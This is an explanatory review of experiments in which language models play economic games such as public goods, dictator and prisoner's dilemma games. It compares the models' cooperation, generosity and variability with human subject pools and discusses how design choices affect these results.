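A selfish player gives nothing if the game has only one round, but over many rounds she may contribute to keep the others contributing. This reason disappears in the last round if she knows it is the last, so a sharp drop in contributions in that round suggests that the earlier ones were strategic.

Not telling models when the game will end avoids that drop. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran a ten-round game but told models only that future interactions were uncertain. They were also concerned that the models' training data might have included the idea that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games.

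The record of earlier rounds determines whom a model can respond to. In *The AI in the Mirror*, players saw only the total contribution and their own points. In a two-player game, a player can work out the other's contribution from the total, but with four players this isn't possible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed models what every player had done but reshuffled the numbers identifying the players each round, so a model could see that somebody had contributed nothing but couldn't recognize that player later. Their record also included the model's own earlier explanations. A model that reads its own statement about setting a good example may contribute again just to stay consistent.

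Whether punishment deters free riding also depends on its price. Suppose seven players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything earns 15.4 tokens more than if she had contributed everything too. If a punishment token costs the punisher 1 and takes away 3, six tokens are enough to make free riding unprofitable, one from each of the other players. If it takes away only 1, they need 16. In both cases, each player would rather let somebody else pay for the punishment.

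### Asking for a contribution at each level

A researcher can measure conditional cooperation by telling the model what the others have contributed:

> You are in a group of four. Each player has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the four of you. You keep the tokens you don't put in. The other three players have put in 10 tokens each. How many do you put in? Reply with one whole number from 0 to 20. Write nothing else.

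The researcher repeats the question with other amounts in place of 10, each in a separate request. A model that fills in a whole table at once may produce a neat pattern simply because it predicts that the table will have one.

| Pattern | Others give 0 | Others give 10 | Others give 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Gives half by default | 10 | 10 | 10 |
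| Gives everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Makes up for what others withhold | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Three of these patterns produce the same answer when the others give 10, so a single level can't tell them apart. With more levels, the researcher can fit a line:

contribution = *a* + *b* × the others' average

For a perfect conditional cooperator, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *b* is 0, the model's contribution doesn't depend on what the others give. With this method, the model also doesn't have to guess what the others will give, so if it gives nothing when they have already given 20, pessimism about them can't be the reason.

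The studies below use rougher methods. They look at how models react to earlier rounds or to scripted partners.

### Choosing between groups with and without sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. Every player also had 20 more tokens, which those in the group with sanctions could spend on rewards or punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3. Each player earned 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed.

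The games ran between January and March 2025, five times for most models but only once for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning effort. A choice counts as free riding if the player contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Joined group with sanctions (%) | Free riding (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 0.06 |
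| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9, final periods | near 0 at the end | 1.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 0.08 |
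| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over the rounds. Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT-4o models became more cooperative and gathered in the group with sanctions. The o1-mini players left that group and contributed less and less, until they contributed nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and defecting, the "unstable" pattern. This pattern has the weakest support because these two played the game only once.

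High contributions didn't always produce high earnings. Rewards only move tokens between players, so without punishment a group that contributes 12.6 tokens on average earns about 47.5 per player. At high effort, o3-mini earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment must have caused the difference, because each punishment token costs the two players involved 4 tokens in total.

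All the models used rewards more than punishments, while people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore question whether the models understand deterrence. But rewarding is less wasteful in this game, and there is little to punish when everyone in a group contributes. A better test would be to add a scripted free rider and see whether the models pay to punish it.

Llama's generosity is harder to interpret because its published explanation was that a full contribution would maximize the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. This is wrong unless rewards from the others make up the loss, since a giver in a full group gets back only a fraction of each token. The explanation did include possible rewards, so Llama may have contributed out of self-interest, whether or not its reasoning was correct. Its contributions also stayed at about 94 percent of its tokens when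 the multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5 instead of 1.6.

Retelling the game as a community project also left Llama's average almost unchanged, at 18.8 tokens. The paper reports no significant effect, but free riding by o1-mini fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent, which is a large change, although each model played the new version only once. Besides changing the story, the new version called the group with sanctions "Accountable", told players that their success depended on how well the group worked together, and asked for the contribution before the explanation instead of after it. Any of these changes could have made o1-mini more cooperative.

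### Adding reasoning to GPT-4o

Li and Shirado tested the effect of reasoning more directly by adding it to a model that normally answers at once. GPT-4o played a single round in a group of four, where it could either keep its points or put them all into a pot that doubled. It cooperated in 96 of 100 runs. When they had GPT-4o break the decision into smaller questions and work through them, cooperation fell by about 60 percent with five or six steps and was 33 percent with 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 57.7 percent.

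The content of the steps may explain part of the fall in contributions. In one published example, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. A model will probably contribute less after writing a step about protecting its own interests, and the same number of steps about the group's welfare might have raised contributions.

They then compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six games. The dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game measure giving or cooperation. The other three are the ultimatum game and two forms of costly punishment, in which either the injured player (second-party punishment) or an onlooker (third-party punishment) can pay to reduce the offender's payoff. The table shows results from 100 runs per model and game.

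| Measure (%) | GPT-4o | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average dictator gift | 49.6 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 29.7 |
| Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | 95 | 16 | 96 | 3 |
| Cooperated, public goods game | 96 | 20 | 100 | 2 |
| Lowest share accepted, ultimatum game | 10.0 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Punished as the injured player | 13 | 4 | 100 | 74 |
| Punished as an onlooker | 98 | 59 | 100 | 81 |

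The reasoning models gave and cooperated less, and mostly punished less too. Li and Shirado interpret this as less willingness to bear costs for others, since o1 didn't become more hostile. Punishment also depended heavily on the model's role. GPT-4o almost always punished as an onlooker but rarely as the injured player, so you couldn't judge its punishment behavior well from a single game.

The DeepSeek models fit the pattern less well. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but DeepSeek-V3, the model without reasoning, cooperated in only 3 percent of prisoner's dilemma runs and 23 percent of public goods runs. R1 punished less than V3 when it was the injured player and more when it was an onlooker.

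In the ten-round game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o first cooperated 95 percent of the time and o1 did so 20 percent of the time. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, and the overall cooperation rate ended below 50 percent. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

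### Comparing 25 models

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including much newer ones, on 38 games. The tests took place no later than April 2026. The cooperation rate combines ten of the games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. It ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

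Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number. The table shows how five models reacted to the other player's previous move and to the end of the game.

| Model | Overall (%) | After the other cooperated (%) | After the other defected (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
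| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The four models above GPT-5 Nano were clearly conditional cooperators, but they behaved differently from one another in round 10, the last round. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether, as a player would if it had cooperated only to keep the other player cooperating. Opus 4.6 cooperated at about the same rate as in round 9. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games.

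Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but adds that the model may just not be inclined to reason backward from the end of the game. A model that copied the other player's last move without counting the rounds would produce much the same figures. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the model, before its last move, whether its choice can still affect later rounds. If it answers no and still cooperates, overlooking the end of the game doesn't explain its cooperation.

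The models' overall cooperation rates are not fully comparable because the models faced different partners. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other as well as scripted players, while nine larger ones, including Opus 4.6, played only scripted players and played each combination once. Conditional cooperators cooperate more often when their partners do. After the first round, Opus 4.6's partners had just cooperated 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had faced the same moves as Opus 4.6 and kept its own reaction rates, it would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. That would remove nearly half of the gap between them, though partners' moves also depend on how a model has treated them.

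Llama-3.3-70B's results show how much the design can matter. The model gave 94 percent of its tokens in *Corrupted by Reasoning* but cooperated only 19.9 percent of the time in Affonso's study. There, it cooperated more often after the other player had defected (22.2 percent) than after the other had cooperated (14.3 percent). Affonso replaced words such as "cooperate" with neutral letters, and according to the supplement, the letter for cooperating sometimes changed between rounds. If the record of past moves listed only letters, a weaker model could easily have misread it. The sanctions and the word "contribute" in *Corrupted by Reasoning* may also have encouraged Llama to give.

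### Does reasoning lower cooperation?

The best evidence on this question comes from changing how much the same model reasons. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't settle it, because the two models also had different training. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which were trained separately but appear in both studies.

| Comparison | Less reasoning (%) | More reasoning (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, one round, with 15 added steps | 96 | 33 |
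| Claude Haiku 4.5, ten games | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten games | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, one round | 23 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, ten games | 31.0 | 36.6 |

The large drops occurred in one-round games, where careful reasoning leads directly to the argument for keeping everything. In repeated games, reasoning can also lead to the conclusion that cooperating may earn more. This is easiest to work out with two players, as in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, because each can respond directly to the other. In larger groups, reasoning models such as o1 and o1-mini did poorly even over many rounds.

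Affonso's study compared more reasoning with less, rather than reasoning with none, because the models without extended reasoning also wrote some text about their choices. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although the last figure comes from one run. The content of a model's reasoning probably matters as much as its length, since asking models what they expected from others made them contribute more in the experiment on stated expectations.

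Affonso considers a model's developer the dominant predictor of its cooperation. The published rates support this mainly for Anthropic, whose four larger models have rates between 69.0 and 71.5 percent. OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 percent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. Across all 25 models, the developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in these rates, but arbitrary groups of the same sizes would account for about 25 percent by chance.

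Differences between versions are at least as striking. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 mini. In Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. These changes are far larger than the effect of turning on reasoning in Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that training matters more than reasoning in repeated games, but they don't show which part of training is responsible. Knowing a model's developer, or whether it is labelled a "reasoning" model, is not enough to reliably predict how the next version will play.

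### Telling a model that it is playing itself

The description of the other players can also change contributions. In *The AI in the Mirror* (August 2025), GPT-4o played with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played with Qwen3-235B. Each pair played 20 rounds, a number announced in advance, and each player could contribute up to 10 points per round. The system prompt identified the other player either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the model's own name. It also included an instruction to prioritize the common good, an instruction to prioritize the model's own payoff, or no goal.

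A selfish player has a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. If both are bound to make the same choice, each earns 16 points when they contribute everything and 10 when they contribute nothing. In the first experiment, models told to be selfish contributed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 points more when both players had that instruction and believed they were playing themselves. But this reasoning can't explain why all four models contributed less, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, when both players had been told to prioritize the common good. When neither prompt included a goal, the differences were at most about half a point.

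The second experiment reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the other player's name each round, and no longer asked for reasoning. The differences shrank to at most 1.3 points, and for two selfish players they were between −0.6 and 0.5. Much of the original effect therefore depended on the reminders, the reasoning or the wording.

In a third experiment, each model actually played with three copies of itself. When told this, Sonnet 4 with the common-good instruction contributed as much as nearly 2.5 points more in some rounds, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The name of the other player can affect contributions, but the direction of the effect depends on the model and on the goal in the prompt.

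### Contributing when it cannot help anyone

Llama contributed steadily at every multiplier, which could mean that some models cooperate by default, without considering what their contributions achieve. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. Players get nothing back from the pool, but if it ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining money with probability *p*.

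If everyone gives 20 units, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore earns the most on average by contributing nothing when *p* is below 0.5 and exactly 120 units in total when *p* is above 0.5. When *p* is zero, any contribution is wasted, so neither caution nor concern for others can explain it. The table shows how many units each model gave when *p* was zero and it played with copies of itself.

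| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, goal stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt described a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. Removing this language changed little. Three models wasted far less when told that only their own final payoff mattered, so they could play differently once the goal was explicit. Without a stated goal, the models may have inferred that their task was to reach the target.

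At positive risks, all the models except Grok 4.20 gave almost the same amount whether the catastrophe was unlikely or nearly certain. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1. When asked separately, Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more at each risk, but this didn't affect their contributions. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk (7.7 units) to an equal share at high risk (20.1). Huynh and colleagues note that a player who strongly dislikes risk might also pay 20 units at every positive risk, so the contributions at zero risk are better evidence of a default.

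The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, but they mostly didn't give more when their partners gave more, as conditional cooperators would. Haiku 4.5 contributed about 15 units when playing with five scripted players who always gave 4, and 8 when the others gave nothing. Qwen3-235B did the reverse, contributing about 20 units when the others gave 4 and about 30 when they gave nothing. Giving less is sensible in this game if others will fill the pool anyway, so an ordinary public goods game without a target would be a better test of conditional cooperation.

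Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 also kept contributing after the outcome was certain. The prompt showed every past contribution but not the running total, so addition errors could explain some of this waste.

Qwen3-235B players typically gave 2 units a round for nine rounds, and then almost all gave nothing in the last one. As a result, groups of six copies reached the target in only 2 percent of games. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but five of these players with one Qwen3-235B player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

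Self-interest doesn't explain this last-round defection when the risk is high. A player who has paid 18 units has 22 left. If her last 2 units complete the target, she keeps 20 for certain. If she withholds them and the risk is 0.9, she keeps 2.2 on average.

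## Comparing a model's choices with a human subject pool

A researcher who compared average contributions in the collective-risk game at only one level of risk could have missed how little most models responded to the risk. Averages can similarly mislead about two common claims, that chatbots are more prosocial than people and that their choices vary less. Jared Wadley's University of Michigan article about an early study of ChatGPT makes both.

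### The steps of a comparison

The researcher first chooses a human subject pool, the group of people to compare the model with. Which pool they choose can determine the result. A model that gives 20 percent in the dictator game is stingy compared with the average in Engel's meta-analysis but generous compared with the men in Eckel and Grossman's experiment.

Next, the researcher gives the model the same rules, sums, number of rounds and answer format that the people had. She then compares the means of their choices, the spread and finally the whole distributions.

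In an invented example, 100 people each divide $100. Sixty give $50 and 40 give nothing, so the average gift is $30. A model that gives $30 every time has the same average, but the standard deviation is $24.50 among the people and zero for the model, and none of the people give $30.

The Wasserstein distance is one measure of the difference between whole distributions. It is the smallest average change that would turn one set of choices into the other. To turn the people's gifts into the model's, 40 gifts have to rise by $30 and 60 have to fall by $20, so the distance is $24. Another measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two sets in the share of choices at or below any given amount. The gap is largest at $30, where 40 percent of the people's gifts and 100 percent of the model's are at or below that amount, so the distance is 0.6.

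### Drawing one human and one model choice

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It compared March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people in 59 countries who had played on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments, between 2015 and 2023. Most were college or high school students. Besides the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, the study included a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players open boxes for money and lose everything if they find a bomb.

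For each role, a program drew one choice from the model's answers and one from the human data. The choice that was more common among people counted as more human. Over 10,000 draws per role, GPT-4 won 45.2 percent of comparisons on average, tied 23.5 percent and lost 31.3 percent. GPT-3.5 won 30.0 percent and lost 45.3 percent. Mei and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 passed this test and GPT-3.5 failed it.

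The invented example shows what passing means. The table compares three possible models with the 100 people.

| Model | Average gift | Wasserstein distance | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives $50 in 60% of answers, otherwise nothing | $30 | $0 | 24 | 52 | 24 |
| Always gives $30 | $30 | $24 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always gives $50 | $50 | $20 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

The model that always gives $50 never loses, although its average is $20 too high and its answers never vary. It does better than the model that copies the human distribution exactly, because the test measures how typical a single choice is. The safest strategy is therefore to always make the most common human choice.

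GPT-4 always offered $50 as the proposer in the ultimatum game, which was the most common human offer, and it never lost a comparison. It also gave $50 every time as a dictator, where it won 46 percent of comparisons and lost 34 percent.

Mei and colleagues point out that a judge who knew how the model behaves could detect it by its lack of variety. About 21 percent of the human dictators gave $50, so in the other 79 percent of pairs the judge knows that the player who gave $50 is GPT-4. If the judge guesses in the remaining pairs, the judge is right about 90 percent of the time overall.

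Evidence apart from this test also indicates that GPT-4 was more generous than people. Its dictator gift of $50 was almost twice the human average of $25.68. As a trustee holding $150, it returned about $89, compared with $59 for people. It cooperated in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma in 91.7 percent of sessions, compared with 45.1 percent of people. It also gave more in the public goods game. As a responder in the ultimatum game, however, it was most often willing to accept as little as $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would do.

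### Later models and the same human data

*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 with the MobLab data. Averaged over the games, the chatbots' Wasserstein distances from people ranged from 20 to 24. Excluding Gemini, which often offered $90 or more in the ultimatum game, the chatbots were only 4 to 13 apart, closer to one another than to people.

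Of the versions in that study, a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023 came closest to the distribution of human choices, probably because its own choices were relatively diverse. The largest Llama 3 and Claude 3 models made less varied choices than the smaller ones, and a later version of GPT-4 made less varied choices than an earlier one in most games. More capable models therefore didn't necessarily match a group of people more closely.

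In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (May 2025) compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with the same human data. They used the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 and 2024 versions of the other models, and collected 100 valid answers from each model in each role.

| Choice | Higher than people | No significant difference reported | Lower than people |
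|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator gift | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | None |
| Ultimatum offer | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 | None |
| Lowest offer accepted | None | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 |
| Public goods contribution | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |

Models gave significantly more than people in only five of the twelve comparisons of gifts, offers and contributions, and three of those five come from the dictator game. Qwen2.5 was more generous than people in two games and less generous in the third, so results for even a single model can support opposite conclusions depending on the game.

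Wang and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation of the choices as a share of the permitted range, averaged over these four roles and the bomb game. It was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama 3.1, 0.110 for Qwen2.5, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 varied almost as much as people did, but it failed the Turing-style test in two roles, more than any other model. GPT-4o passed in every role even though it varied little. DeepSeek-V3 ran at a default temperature of 0.3, compared with 1 for GPT-4o, which may explain part of its narrow spread.

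The answer format changed the results too. Replacing an open answer with a list of 21 options significantly changed the average choice in 11 of 20 combinations of model and role. Adding a persona did so in about 36 percent of tests, and affected ultimatum responders most and public goods contributions least. A model can therefore look more or less generous than people depending on whether the prompt offers a list.

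Other evidence, including the mixed results of Polachek and colleagues, also suggests that only some models are more prosocial than people. According to *Nicer Than Humans*, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people in the prisoner's dilemma, while Llama 3 mostly exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model playing the prisoner's dilemma either cooperated far more than people, whose cooperation rates range from 20 to 50 percent, or didn't cooperate at all.

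### Why repeated answers are not a population

Low variation is a more consistent finding, but its meaning is not obvious because human data usually show how people differ from one another, while a model's repeated answers show how much that one model varies. Mei and colleagues note that a single person asked the same question many times might vary as little as a chatbot.

Even a perfect match between the two distributions wouldn't make the model equivalent to a population. Suppose that each person in the invented example always gives the same amount. If everyone plays twice, 60 people give $50 both times and 40 give nothing both times. The model that gives $50 in 60 percent of its answers looks identical after one question, but if a researcher draws pairs of independent answers from it, 48 percent of the pairs contain one gift of $50 and one of nothing. The model's answers don't come from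 lasting individuals, so researchers can't use them to learn, for example, whether the people who give as dictators also return money as trustees.

Drawing a thousand answers from a model gives a precise estimate of what it does under one prompt, but the sample still contains only one model. With that many draws, even a tiny difference from the human average can be statistically significant.

Raising the temperature doesn't create different individuals either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, working draft, June 2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It covered 360 configurations, combining six model sizes, five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, base and post-trained versions, and three framings. Higher temperatures spread the answers around one typical choice, whereas human choices cluster around several.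 Pooling different configurations raised the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the human value of 0.200.

The members of a pool of model configurations differ from one another, as people do. But the researcher decides which configurations to include and how many of each, and the pool can match the spread of human choices without matching how those choices cluster. It therefore still needs to be checked against human data.

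### Fixed strategies over several rounds

Teo's title refers to level-*k* theory, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason. In a beauty contest where players guess a number from 0 to 100 and aim for two thirds of the average guess, a level-0 player guesses 50 without thinking strategically. A level-1 player expects others to guess 50 and guesses 33, and a level-2 player expects 33 and guesses 22. People's guesses spread over several levels and average about 37, while each Qwen model mostly guessed one or two numbers.

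Teo argues that models retrieve a level that fits the type of game and keep to it. The largest model fits this theory poorly in the beauty contest, because it answered 44.44 at every temperature, which doesn't match any of the levels. Starting at 100 and taking two thirds twice gives 44.44, so the model may have reasoned from the maximum instead of the midpoint.

His results from the public goods game are clearer. Contributions by 96 people in St. Gallen fell by 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds. The models' average contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Even when the prompt identified the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model almost always contributed its usual amount. Some of the larger models that Affonso tested stopped cooperating at the end, so stronger models may not keep contributing in the final round.

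Contributions by models other than Qwen often don't decline either. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of the public goods game than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. The setup did allow a decline, since a simple program that cooperated conditionally reduced its contribution from 48 to 7 percent of its endowment in the same environment.

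Teo interprets the flat contributions as a failure to update beliefs during the game. But his largest model did respond to others when asked directly, giving 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens, depending on the temperature, for each extra token the others contributed on average. This is close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7.

A lack of variety among the players could reconcile these results. Suppose each of four players contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution of the other three in the previous round. If everyone starts at 10 tokens, everyone keeps contributing 10 because the average never changes. If a free rider who contributes nothing replaces one player, the other three drop to 8 tokens, then 7.2, and eventually approach 6.7. Human groups usually contain some free riders, but a group of identical models may contain none. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by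 adding a scripted free rider to a group of models.

### Groups that resemble people and players who don't

Conversely, a group's average can look human even though the individual players don't. In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues repeated a large human experiment with language models in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. Players in a network chose each round whether to cooperate, and their choice applied to all their neighbors. Two cooperating neighbors earned 7 points each. A defector earned 10 points from a cooperating neighbor, who earned nothing, and two defectors earned nothing. The prompts called the choices "GREEN" and "BROWN" so that the models wouldn't recognize the prisoner's dilemma.

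Of nine open-weight models, Llama 4 came closest to the human cooperation rate in the first test, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Cooperation fell early and then stabilized, as in the human experiment. The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated and the standard deviation between players, in percentage points.

| Network | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
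|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular grid | 36.8 | 17.0 | 29.1 | 6.9 |
| Uneven numbers of neighbors | 40.5 | 15.8 | 31.4 | 14.8 |
| Grid, neighbors change each round | 29.2 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 4.7 |
| Uneven, neighbors change each round | 32.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 8.9 |

The averages differ by 4 to 9 points, but in three of the four networks people varied more than twice as much as the Llama 4 players. The averages are also similar partly because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues picked the closest of nine models. The other models produced very different levels of cooperation.

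They also compared the human players with simulated ones who all cooperated at random with the same probability. In the fixed network with uneven numbers of neighbors, the random players' cooperation rates were closer to the human distribution (a Wasserstein distance of 0.074) than Llama 4's were (0.091). The same was true on the grid with changing neighbors. Llama 4's rates were closer in the uneven network with changing neighbors.

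The players' reactions also differed. A person's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbors had just cooperated and on that person's own last move. On the fixed grid, Llama 4 players that had just defected reacted to their neighbors in the opposite way from people. Replacing 20 percent of the players with random ones brought some results closer to the human data but didn't correct these reactions.

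This matters if someone uses the simulation to predict the effect of a new policy. Suppose a town wants to know whether publishing the number of households that save water would encourage others to do so. A model that matches the current average but responds to neighbors' behavior differently than people do could predict an increase in water saving when the policy would actually reduce it.

### Predicting how generous people are

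A researcher can also ask a model to predict how people would choose, rather than have it play the game. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) gave GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat the instructions from 108 dictator game experiments in 12 countries and asked them to estimate how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose. Bard and Bing often misunderstood the task or made up information.

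In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 42.4 percent, while people gave an average of 30.6 percent. Its prediction was too high in 74 of the games. Capraro and colleagues could also compare the full distributions for 41 experiments.

| Gift | People (%) | GPT-4's prediction (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 34.7 | 22.3 |
| Half | 25.9 | 15.7 |
| Everything | 8.5 | 21.6 |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that gifts would cluster at these three amounts. Its main error was to overestimate the share of people who give everything by 13 percentage points. This is enough to raise the predicted average gift by about 13 points, roughly the size of the overall error. GPT-4 also predicted fewer equal splits than people made, so the error wasn't a general overestimate of fairness.

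GPT-4 also correctly predicted that people would give less often if they could take money. But it expected people to give about 18 percent on average in those games, and they actually took about 17 percent. In a version with only two options, the wording strongly affected people's choices. When the prompt described giving as "boosting" the recipient, 5 percent were altruistic, compared with 29 percent when it described keeping the money as "stealing". GPT-4 predicted 37 and 55 percent.

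A later version of the study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), added GPT-4o, which also underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. This extends the finding to one more model from the same company but isn't an independent replication. The optimism may not carry over to newer models or other games, since in Yan and colleagues' study GPT-5.2 underestimated how much human trustees return.

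GPT-4 gave $50 every time in Mei and colleagues' dictator game, yet it predicted that people would give many different amounts, so it had apparently learned something about how people differ. A researcher who wants to simulate a human population may get closer by asking the model to predict the distribution than by collecting a hundred of its own choices, though GPT-4 overestimated how much people give.

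## Testing the effect of assigned identities and prompt language

Researchers can give a model a different identity in each run to try to make its choices vary as people's do. They can also translate the prompt to test whether the language affects how the model plays.

| What changes | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Values | "You are selfish." | Whether the model acts on an instruction |
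| Identity | "You are a 45-year-old nurse and a Republican." | Whether the model chooses as such people do |
| Language | The same rules in Vietnamese | Whether the choice depends on the language |

Telling a model that it is selfish is close to telling it to give little, so a small gift mainly shows that the model followed the instruction. Assigning it an age or a political party doesn't specify how to play, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about such people. A perfect translation of the prompt adds no information, so any change in the model's choices would come from the language itself.

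### Telling the model what to value

In an early study, *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) told GPT-3.5 to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish. The model followed the altruistic and selfish instructions to some extent but had trouble adjusting to what its partner did.

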